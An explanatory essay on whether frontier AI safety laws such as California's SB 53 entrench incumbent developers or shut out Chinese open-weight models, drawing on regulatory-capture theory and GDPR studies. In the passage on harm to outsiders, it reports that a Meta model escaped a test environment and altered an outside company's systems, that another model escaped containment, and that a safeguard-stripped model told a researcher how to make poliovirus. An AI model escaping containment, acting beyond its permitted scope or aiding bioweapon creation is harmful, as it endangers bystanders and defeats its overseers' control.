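# Do frontier AI safety standards entrench incumbents or shut out foreign rivals?

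## What frontier AI safety rules require and why they are accused of blocking competition

Frontier AI safety rules are laws, standards and company policies meant to prevent disasters involving the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2025, the European Union has its own, and members of the US Congress have proposed several bills. Critics say that these rules protect leading companies from newer and smaller competitors, and that they keep out foreign models, especially Chinese ones. Defenders answer that an advanced model can injure people who never bought or used it, and that competition alone gives companies too little reason to prevent this.

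A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Legislators usually identify it by the amount of computation used to train it. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This threshold is a rough proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no finding in machine learning ties it to catastrophic risk. OpenAI's small model o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

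### Who competes at the frontier

A frontier model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms make them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the incumbents, meaning the established leaders. Meta, Microsoft and xAI also build large models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. An entrant is a company trying to break into this market or catch up with its leaders.

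The incumbents mostly sell closed models, which stay on computers the seller controls and which customers pay to send requests to. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that capture what a model has learned (Centre for Future Generations, *Beyond the binary*). Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models. Any hosting company can offer the same one, so nobody can charge much more than it costs to run. A start-up can also build a product on an open-weight model without training anything from scratch. Many American companies do this with Chinese models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). Open release also gives smaller American laboratories that cannot outspend the leaders, such as Reflection AI, a way to enter the market.

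Chinese developers are therefore both entrants and foreign suppliers, which is a large part of why people conflate the two complaints.

### Four kinds of rule

The most common rule requires developers to publish a safety plan and report accidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a published plan among the elements common to all nine. SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what they do if it does, and how they guard its weights against theft. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Frontier developers of every size must report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over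 a model that injures someone, to California's emergency office within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours. Each company sets its own danger thresholds, which the state enforces, and SB 53 doesn't require models to pass any test.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires outside evaluation of large frontier developers, which must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, the auditor's pay may not depend on the verdict, and the auditor may read the unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the company followed the Act and its own plan, so a company could pass with a weak plan and a dangerous model. Even so, the duty is contested. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's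 comparison of the three state laws, notes that only Illinois imposes it. Drafts of the California and New York laws also included outside evaluation, but CSIS records that legislators removed it amid industry opposition.

A stricter approach is to require approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, as a full licensing regime, under which a developer could not release an advanced model until a new regulator in the Commerce Department had approved it. Under licensing, a company no longer controls its release date. For an entrant funded by its last round of investment, three months of waiting may well cost more than the paperwork.

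Finally, a government can exclude a supplier on security grounds because of who the supplier is or where it comes from. MacCarthy recounts that in the summer of 2026, some US officials suggested they were about to impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Their stated grievance was distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which they alleged Chinese developers had done with American models. That complaint is closer to one about copying than one about safety. Pacific Forum (2025), a foreign-policy institute, makes a more direct security argument. It draws an analogy to Volt Typhoon, a campaign in which Chinese hackers planted code in American critical infrastructure for later use, and warns that a state could turn widely used Chinese models into weapons too. Exclusion matters a lot for competition because, unlike under the other rules,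 the supplier cannot get back in by testing or disclosing more.

### Laws, voluntary standards and company policies

The same safety plan can be a legal duty, a promise that companies make jointly, or one company's private policy, and the consequences of abandoning it depend on which it is. A large developer that breaks the Illinois law faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that drops a voluntary standard, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading AI companies signed in May 2024, risks mainly embarrassment, and a company that finds its own policy inconvenient can rewrite it.

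In practice these forms overlap. The California legislature stated in SB 53 that major developers had already made publishing safety plans an industry practice, and that it was making the plans compulsory because reporting was uneven. A company under SB 53 still writes its own plan, but it must follow that plan and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. CSIS observes that modest bills mirroring industry practice have become law while more demanding ones have failed, and that Anthropic published a proposed framework expressly as a recommendation to legislators. This pattern is consistent with the industry writing its own rules, but also with legislators choosing requirements that companies had shown they could meet.

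Voluntary schemes can also put pressure on companies to comply. Since June 2026 the US government has run a programme in which developers give it access to models before release. MacCarthy calls the programme "voluntary in name only" because any company that refuses risks export controls. Safety and consumer groups still think such schemes are too weak. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other signatories argue that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and ask for binding government standards.

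### The two complaints

The entrenchment complaint is that a rule leaves incumbents stronger against domestic entrants than they would be without it, usually because complying costs a small company no less than a large one. People in the industry were already saying this in November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* described their view that government rules would benefit only the biggest players, and replied that not every safety rule is regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. A more recent critic, Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir, is harder to dismiss as a resentful competitor because he is an investor in Anthropic. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reported in September 2026 Lonsdale's warning that the rules Anthropic and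 OpenAI favour could produce an oligopoly.

The protectionism complaint is that a rule favours domestic suppliers over foreign ones. A safety rule should restrict foreign products more heavily if they are more dangerous, so unequal treatment is disguised protectionism only where the rule's public purpose doesn't explain it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, combines both complaints, arguing that the big American laboratories are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial advantage.

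A rule can entrench incumbents without discriminating against foreign companies, or the reverse. A licence that cost every developer $20 million a year, whatever its nationality, would take 0.2 percent of sales from a company with sales of $10 billion and 40 percent from a start-up with sales of $50 million. Chinese and American companies with the same sales would pay the same share, so the licence would favour large companies but not domestic ones. A ban on models trained in China, with no other requirements, would discriminate by origin. An American start-up would pay nothing to comply and would lose some of its toughest competitors, as incumbents would. The ban would not raise the start-up's costs relative to those of incumbents unless the start-up was building on Chinese weights.

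Some rules are harder to classify. Suppose a law required every developer, foreign or domestic, to be able to switch off all copies of its model. A closed developer could comply, but an open-weight developer could not, because other people run copies of its model on their own machines. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the law would still fall largely on foreign suppliers, though it would also affect American open-weight entrants.

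### Effect, motive and justification

A rule's effect on competition, its backers' motives and its justification are separate questions. Measuring the effect means comparing market entry, exit and prices under the rule with what they would have been without it. The evidence for motive is in lobbying records and private correspondence. To be justified, the rule must reduce a real harm, and there should be no equally good rule that does less damage to competition.

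Anthropic's support for a bill doesn't prove that the bill would shield it from competition, though arguments about AI policy often jump from motive to effect in this way. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that a fierce technology lobby opposed the Illinois audits, but that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join it. Even if the two companies stood aside because they could afford auditors and hoped that others could not, an auditor would still catch a company that had ignored its own safety plan.

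Self-interest does not reliably lead companies to support strict rules. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and thought it read like business interests winning out over safety. Critics have therefore accused Anthropic both of wanting rules to shut out competitors and of wanting weak rules to spare itself. Either charge may be right about a particular bill, but self-interest could explain support for strict or weak rules, so it is not a basis for judging which bill is bad.

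Safety rules can hinder competition even when their supporters are sincere. Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media signed the letter to the Senate, and neither has a frontier model to sell. The signatories want mandatory independent audits, and they want states to remain free to add their own requirements. Those may be good ideas, but they would cost money, and a laboratory with forty employees would pay the same for an audit whatever the motives of the people who proposed it.

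Motive is still worth knowing because it helps readers decide which parts of a bill to check. If an incumbent helped draft the bill, the definitions and exemptions are worth checking closely. But even a full record of motives has limits as evidence. A company that already pays for careful testing loses business to one that doesn't, so it will want a law that makes its competitor pay too. An honest company would therefore lobby for the same bill as a predatory one, and might use the same words.

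### Harm to people outside the sale

The best general argument for safety rules is that some of the harm falls on people outside the transaction, which economists call an externality. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* argues that without enforceable standards that apply to every AI company, some will cut corners for profit and the rest of society will bear the consequences.

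This has already happened on a small scale. MacCarthy reports that during a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because a testing contractor had misconfigured the environment. The model then altered an outside company's internal systems. That company was a bystander, so it had no price to negotiate or supplier to drop. Meta disclosed the breach nearly four weeks after making the model available to the public. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

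Lawsuits may be enough to deter ordinary accidents, but they work less well for very large ones. SB 53 concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit stops adding to its caution once the damages would exceed its assets. A start-up reaches that point long before Google does. This weakens the case for preventing entrenchment by exempting small companies, because liability restrains them least. The California legislature still exempted them from the heavier duties to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, though it acknowledged in the same statute that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks.

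Opponents of licensing would rather punish misuse than restrict access. Platformer compares this to letting anyone buy a hammer and punishing assault. That approach works when a single misuse does limited damage and the police can find the culprit afterwards. It looks much weaker in a case MacCarthy describes. A researcher asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The case is also a problem for safety rules, because safeguards that users can remove may protect nobody. MacCarthy does not think this justifies exempting open-weight models, and argues that a government could still bar hosting platforms and cloud companies from carrying a model that had failed its review.

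None of this reasoning depends on where a model comes from. Damage to an outside company's systems is just as harmful if the model was American. MacCarthy therefore wants the same safety conditions for every model on the US market, open or closed, foreign or domestic. Harsher treatment for Chinese models would be justified only if their origin itself adds danger, and showing that requires evidence of the kind of state interference that Pacific Forum fears.

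## Economic theory: when a safety rule helps the firms it regulates

### Why an industry would ask for rules

Most accusations of regulatory capture trace back to *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler asked why a powerful industry would seek rules from the state instead of money. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, though the industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash. He reasoned that a subsidy attracts new firms that share it, so existing companies prefer control over entry, which keeps the gain with them.

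Consumers are badly placed to resist because each of several million customers loses too little to bother, while a handful of producers with a lot at stake can organise a lobby. Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication.

Some of Stigler's evidence comes from limits on truck weight, which every American state had imposed by the early 1930s. Trucks damage roads and also compete with railways. Stigler compared the limits in 48 states and found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railway hauls were long (so trucks took less business from trains), and where roads were better. These factors explain about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Both the public interest in protecting roads and the private interests of farmers and railways had shaped the limits.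 For six-wheel trucks, the effect of road quality can't be distinguished from chance, though Stigler reported all three factors as significant.

In theory, regulation can favor small firms over the largest ones. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Stigler argued that this was because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The same may be true of AI start-ups, which would help explain why legislators exempt them.

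A critic in ProMarket who otherwise admires Stigler's article thinks he "overclaims" in his most famous line. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of the claim, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He argues that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and may still favour large firms. Drug approval is one of his examples, because an established company can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than a small innovator.

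### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how such rules win public support. After joining a federal price-monitoring council in 1976, Yandle found that many regulators already knew the economics he had expected to teach them, and that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. He explained this by an alliance like the one between Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because bars are their competition. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public.

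Yandle also argued that regulators choose blunt rules because they want to minimise mistakes, enforcement work and friction with legislators. A simple rule that applies to everyone helps with most of these. Uniform rules are also the kind that burden small companies most.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle described the theory as "perhaps novel but crude". It is crude in one way that matters a lot for AI. The bootleggers' trade is illegal anyway, so they have no costs of complying with the closing law, but an AI company that supports a testing requirement usually has to do the testing. Whether it gains depends on how its testing costs compare with what it wins from its rivals.

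### Raising rivals' costs

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman compare raising a competitor's costs with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive a competitor out and hopes to recover the money later. They argue that raising the competitor's costs is a better strategy because it can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor survives, and doesn't require large financial reserves. They add that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company that wants it.

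Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The dominant firm sells whatever the fringe does not supply:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here x is the dominant firm's output, D is total demand at price p, S is the fringe's supply, and a is the strength of the strategy. When the strategy raises the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), the fringe supplies less and the price goes up. If the dominant firm keeps its output constant, the price rises by

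Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

where ΔMC is the rise in the fringe's marginal cost, s is how many more units the fringe supplies when the price rises by 1, and d is how many fewer units customers then buy. The strategy is sure to pay if Δp is greater than the rise in the dominant firm's own average cost. If the fringe's marginal cost rises by 1 and s is three times d, the price rises by 0.75, so the dominant firm would gain from a rule that cost it anything less than 0.75 a unit. If customers walk away at the slightest increase, d is very large and the gain disappears.

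The traditional theory dealt mainly with costs that vary with output, as Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. But much of the cost of AI safety, such as the cost of a safety plan or an audit, is fixed. Fixed costs do harm mainly by driving small companies out of the market or keeping them from starting.

A safety rule can drive out a rival and still leave the incumbent worse off. Suppose an incumbent sells 100 units and an entrant sells 10, both at a price of 10 and a unit cost of 8. The incumbent earns 200 and the entrant 20. A safety rule then costs each of them 25, which the entrant cannot cover, so it leaves. If the incumbent takes over the entrant's sales at the old price, it earns 220 minus 25, or 195. If it can also raise the price to 10.5 without losing any customers, it earns 275 minus 25, or 250.

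| Whom the rule binds | Price | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| Both | 10 | 195 | 0 (leaves) |
| Both | 10.5 | 250 | 0 (leaves) |
| Only the entrant | 10 | 220 | 0 (leaves) |
| Only the incumbent | 10 | 175 | 20 |

If the two companies have the same margin and face the same fixed cost, the incumbent will always be worse off at the old price. The cost drives out the entrant only if it is larger than the entrant's whole profit, and that profit is the most the incumbent can gain when the entrant leaves. To come out ahead, the incumbent needs something more, such as cheaper compliance or the departure of several rivals at once. If two entrants of this size left, it would earn 240 minus 25, or 215, at the old price.

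Otherwise it needs to raise its price by half a percent, to about 10.05, to restore its old profit. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, therefore propose to judge claims of exclusion by whether the rivals' disadvantage lets a company raise its price. An incumbent at the AI frontier may struggle to do so while customers can switch to cheap open-weight models. A safety rule that removed one closed start-up would do little to help the incumbent raise its price, but one that removed the open-weight models could help a great deal.

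A safety rule that raises the incumbent's profit can also benefit society. At a price of 10.5, customers pay 55 more in total, the entrant loses 20 and the incumbent gains 50. The net loss is 25, which equals the incumbent's spending on compliance. If the rule prevents more than 25 of harm to outsiders, society gains overall, even though the incumbent has lost its only competitor. This calculation omits anything the entrant would have invented and the price cuts it would have forced later.

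### Other ways to burden a rival

Legislators often exempt products already on sale to avoid disrupting the people who use them. With such an exemption, the incumbent in the example would pay nothing while the entrant still paid 25, so the incumbent would gain even if prices did not rise. This matters more for chemical plants than for AI models, because frontier developers replace their models so often that an exemption for existing ones would soon be worth little unless it also covered updates.

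Control of the test may last longer. A company that helps write a test can steer it towards one its own product already passes, and a mandatory standard then costs the company almost nothing. If a regulator adopted an incumbent's internal benchmark, the incumbent would carry on testing as before while other firms rebuilt their testing around it.

A rule that requires audits can also create a shortage of qualified auditors. There may be few who both understand frontier models and meet the independence rules in Illinois. A large developer can book a team for years, and a start-up may then have to wait or pay more. Salop and Scheffman describe a similar strategy in which a dominant firm bids up the price of an input that its rivals need.

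Delays from safety reviews can also favor incumbents. Stigler cites a finding that the administrative costs of federal review, including delay, made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 percent more expensive than gas sold within a state. An incumbent can keep selling its old model while its new one is under review, but an entrant may have nothing to sell. If a model earns money for a year before better ones displace it, a three-month review takes away a quarter of that time.

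### Rules that enlarge a market

Regulated companies can also gain without hurting any competitor if customers buy more from an industry they trust. In 1979, the economist Hayne Leland studied this possibility in markets where buyers cannot judge quality before they pay.

Suppose careful sellers make a product that costs them 10 and is worth 12 to buyers, while an equal number of careless sellers make one that costs 5 and is worth 6. Buyers who cannot tell the products apart will pay at most the average value, 9. The careful sellers cannot cover their costs at that price, so they stop selling and only the worse product remains. If a minimum standard removes the careless sellers, buyers will pay up to 12 and the careful sellers will return. The standard hurts the careless sellers and any customers who were happy with a cheaper product.

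A bank that refuses to give an AI agent access to its accounts might change its mind if the agent passed an independent audit. Incumbents would benefit, but a start-up that passed the audit might benefit more because it lacks their reputation. In that case, a minimum standard would lower a barrier to entry.

Leland found that an industry that sets its own minimum standard is likely to set it too high. Metzger re-examined the theory in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, and agreed with Leland that a minimum standard may or may not benefit society, but found that some of his conclusions fail under different assumptions about suppliers' costs. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland also acknowledged that compulsory licensing would probably be worse than certification, which tells buyers which products have passed and leaves the others on sale. For frontier AI, certification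 has a serious gap, because a label doesn't protect people other than the buyer and seller.

### Rules that bind only the leaders

Everything so far assumes that the entrant has to comply. If the rule covers only companies that sell more than 50 units, the incumbent in the example pays 25 and its profit falls to 175, while the entrant still earns 20. The entrant may even gain if the duty raises the incumbent's cost of serving each customer, for instance by requiring it to monitor every conversation. If the price rises to 10.2 as a result, the entrant would earn 22. California's heavier duties likewise apply only to companies above a revenue threshold.

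A threshold gives a company just below it a reason not to grow. Each extra unit earns a profit of 2, so a company selling 50 units would need to sell at least 13 more to cover the new compliance cost of 25, and some companies would stay at 50. The protection for small entrants can therefore hold back the mid-sized challenger that the incumbent has most reason to fear, although legislators can reduce this effect by phasing in the duties. The leaders may also recover some of their loss if customers see compliance as a sign of quality.

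### Formal models of AI regulation

Most of the formal work on AI studies a supply chain in which one company builds a general-purpose model and others adapt it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a developer that brings a model to some level of safety and a specialist that improves it for a particular use. The two agree in advance how to split the revenue, which in the simplest version depends only on the safety of the final product. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the specialist's finished product, or both.

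With the parameters Laufer and colleagues use and an equal split of revenue, each company adds 0.25 when there is no rule, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. If the regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its existing level, the developer can invest nothing, because it knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's payoff rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to 0.0049. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, for every split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

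"Regulate uses, not models" is a popular slogan among people who worry about burdening innovation. In this economic model, a weak rule on uses reduces safety very slightly, but it enriches the upstream company at its customer's expense.

Rules on both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, each company adds 0.5, safety doubles and each earns 0.25. They don't do this voluntarily because once the developer has invested, the specialist earns more by adding only 0.25. The rule lets each rely on the other, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation. So a company that lobbies for a rule may expect to profit from it even if the rule shuts no one out. The model has only one developer and assumes that customers pay for safety, so it can't show whether a rule would exclude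 a second developer.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) adds competition between downstream firms. One provider sells access to a model to several identical firms with similar products. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, each firm bargains over its access fee and adds its own safety training, and then the firms compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, but the provider still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

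Minimum standards do not backfire under these assumptions. If the provider does less, the firms make up the difference to reach the level of safety they want. Competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, while the provider may invest too little because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. A moderate standard for the provider can therefore raise profits across the industry, but a very strict one might make the provider leave the market. Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining, so the backfiring result seems to depend on modelling choices that nobody has yet checked against real contracts. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risk, which is the main justification for frontier rules, and it cannot show how a standard would affect a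 small firm because it assumes that all firms are identical.

The EU rewards openness by exempting some open-source models from documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer would respond to such rules. In its model, a developer with a finished product decides how open to make it and pays a penalty if it is less open than the regulator requires. Openness makes the product cheaper for a specialist to adapt but reduces the developer's revenue. The developer opens it up only if the penalty is larger than the lost fees and release costs, minus the gains in reputation and savings on hosting.

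If the original model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both the developer and the specialist, since the specialist's improvements create more revenue to share. If the model is strong, the rule shifts money from the developer to the specialist. If the threshold is too demanding relative to the penalty, the developer keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, leaving both companies poorer with no gain in openness. This kind of exemption either helps the specialist or has no effect on it, so it hardly fits the usual account of a leading firm using regulation to protect itself. But Qiu and colleagues leave out competition between developers, and they treat openness as generally beneficial without counting the risk of misuse.

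*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes competition between an incumbent and a later entrant. In the first period, the incumbent sets its fee and how open its model is, and a customer builds an application on that model. In the second, a rival model becomes available. Experience with the incumbent's model makes the customer reluctant to switch, but openness makes switching easier because published tools and information also make the rival model easier to adopt.

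When a customer learns quickly, the incumbent charges a low fee at first to keep that customer later. A law that requires full openness can make switching so attractive that the incumbent gives up on keeping the customer and raises its fee while it can. The entrant wins the business, but the higher fee can reduce early investment in the application so much that society as a whole loses. If the customer can take its experience to the new supplier, the problem may disappear. The result applies to disclosure that helps people adapt a model. Publishing a safety plan, as SB 53 requires, would do little to help a customer switch.

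### Is AI unusually easy to capture?

Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI is unusually prone to regulatory capture. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson makes a related case, starting from Olson's point that the benefits of a bad rule go to a few companies while the costs are spread across the public. The frontier has few companies, but Olson's argument works best when producers face only unorganised consumers, and AI companies also face one another. Xu and colleagues report that in July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations published a letter defending open weights. A rule that hurt open-weight developers would therefore have well-funded opponents, and the outcome would depend on which part of the industry was stronger.

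Dickinson's argument also relies on regulators' need for the industry's expertise, and this part is more convincing. Developers know things about their models that no outsider can learn without access, and a law that lets each company write its own safety thresholds makes regulators' dependence on developers part of the rules. But governments can reduce that dependence by hiring their own evaluators and demanding access before release, and whether they do so is a political choice.

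Dickinson is also right that legislators have to guess where a fast-moving technology is going. Guesswork produces bad rules, but it doesn't explain why those rules would favour incumbents. A mistaken compute threshold could just as easily burden the leaders and miss a dangerous small model. The bias towards incumbents develops later, if lawmakers never update the rule and it continues to fit the products that existed when they wrote it.

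Dickinson adds that new technologies tend to provoke panic, and then hasty laws. In Yandle's terms, frightened people become "Baptists", who support regulation on moral grounds, and AI regulation has many such supporters. But people would be just as frightened if the danger were real, so their fear shows only that there is an opportunity for capture.

The premises make a decent case that AI regulation is vulnerable. The claim that it is unusually vulnerable is harder to defend, because drugs, aircraft and banking also combine large companies, technical rules and a nervous public. The argument would need to show that AI is worse. Dickinson's alternative, relying on the courts and general law, also has a competitive bias. A lawsuit that costs 25 to defend would eliminate the entrant in the example just as surely as the safety rule did.

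### What has to be measured

Small changes in the numbers reverse the theory's prediction. In the example, the incumbent profits if the price can rise above 10.05 and loses if a cheap open-weight model holds it at 10. If the incumbent was already doing all the required testing, its extra cost is close to zero and it profits at either price. Determining which of these cases describes the AI industry requires data on how much compliance adds to each company's existing spending and how prices change after competitors leave.

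The companies that never started are the hardest to count because they have no accounts to inspect. Researchers can only estimate their number by comparing regulated markets with similar unregulated ones. They also have to estimate the rule's benefit. If the rule costs society 25, then regardless of who lobbied for it, it is worth having if it prevents 30 of harm but not if it prevents only 20.

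## Statistical studies: what earlier regulation did to small and large firms

The American frontier AI laws are too new for there to be much data on companies entering and leaving the market under them. There is better data on older regulation. Among rules for digital companies, economists have studied the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) especially closely. The GDPR limits how companies collect, share and store personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It applies to any company that serves people in the EU, including foreign ones, and fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger.

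Like a frontier safety rule, the GDPR requires work that is almost as great for a small company as for a large one, such as appointing a data protection officer and auditing internal processes. The GDPR also makes a basic input, data, more expensive to use, which most safety rules do not.

### Did the GDPR concentrate the market?

Websites use outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors and host videos. When a page loads, the visitor's browser contacts each vendor directly, so an outsider can see which vendors a site uses. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) used this to track the vendors on more than 27,000 leading websites through 2018, over a connection that made every visit appear to come from France.

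One week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep the big vendors, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, mainly because of vendors owned by Google and Facebook. Those companies could have gained share without winning new business. If a market leader holds 50 of 100 contracts and customers cancel 15, including 2 of the leader's, its share rises from 50 to about 56 percent even though it has fewer contracts.

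| Change since before enforcement | After one week | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration, all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

The increase in concentration disappeared within months for the market as a whole, but part of it lasted in advertising, which regulators had criticised most. The recovery in vendor numbers is hard to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for over a decade, so they may still have had fewer than they would have had without the GDPR. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have started adding vendors again because they saw little enforcement. The study's main weakness is that it has no clean control group, because the GDPR affects so many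 websites outside Europe. Johnson and colleagues therefore put most weight on the first week, when little else could have changed.

*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found higher concentration. Even sites with audiences outside the EU, which the law did not bind, reduced their connections to vendors.

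Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites themselves chose the big vendors. A large vendor may offer a better product, or it may look like a smaller legal risk. Legal risk could also matter for AI, since a bank that became liable for its AI supplier's mistakes might choose a well-known supplier over a start-up, even if the start-up had complied with every rule.

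Johnson and colleagues also found that sites with a small share of European visitors dropped more vendors than sites with a large share or none. They suspect the penalty is the reason, because a fine based on worldwide revenue can far exceed what a company earns from a few Europeans. A rule that treats every nationality alike can therefore burden foreign companies most when they do little business where it applies.

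### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported much larger effects. The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store quarterly from July 2016 to October 2019. The store held 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a million of them during 2018. The study concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the entry of new ones by 47 percent.

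The apps that left had few users, so few people missed them. The drop in new apps could do more harm, because developers cannot predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues used a model of the app market to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

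In a response published at the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns blamed Google for much of the exit. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it then removed outdated ones on a larger scale than ever before. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, well before GDPR enforcement began. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number in its store stayed constant between the first and second quarters of 2018, although its developers faced the same law.

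This objection seriously weakens the exit figure. It weakens the entry figure less, because Janßen and colleagues show that the flow of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't have been the cause. But entry had started falling in both stores before the law took effect. Developers may have been preparing for the GDPR, or the market may have been maturing, and there is no group of apps outside the law's reach that could show which explanation is right.

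A count of apps also doesn't measure whether small developers fared worse than large ones. A survey of 650 German developers in the same paper is more direct evidence of the effects of compliance. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey may understate the effect because developers who had gone out of business could not answer.

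### Profits and production costs

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, used the accounts of 276,638 patent-holding companies in 31 countries outside the EU from 2011 to 2020. They did not know how much each company sold to Europeans, so they estimated its exposure from the share of consumer sales in its industry and country that went to the EU in 2010. They compared more and less exposed companies before and after 2018.

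Among technology companies, profits fell by 2.1 percent for each standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of extra exposure. Sales did not change, so the companies seem to have lost money from compliance rather than from losing customers. An earlier working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), reported an 8 percent fall in profits across all industries and almost double that among small technology companies. In the 2024 version, the effect across all industries is too small to distinguish from zero.

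The evidence on company size is also weaker than it was. Frey and Presidente found that profits fell about two percentage points more at companies with few employees than at those with many, but they found no difference when they measured size by sales. Their database overrepresents large, old and productive companies, and they ask readers to treat the comparison with caution. They also don't firmly claim that the GDPR caused the fall in profits, since something else might have affected companies that sell to Europe. The effect seems to fade from 2019, but that year supplied only about 5 percent of the observations, so the fading may reflect a lack of data.

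*Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, by Koski and Valmari, compares European companies with American ones between 2014 and 2018. Profit margins at data-intensive European companies grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than at their American counterparts, and small and medium-sized companies did worst. The data end in 2018, the year enforcement began, so they cannot show whether the smaller companies later caught up.

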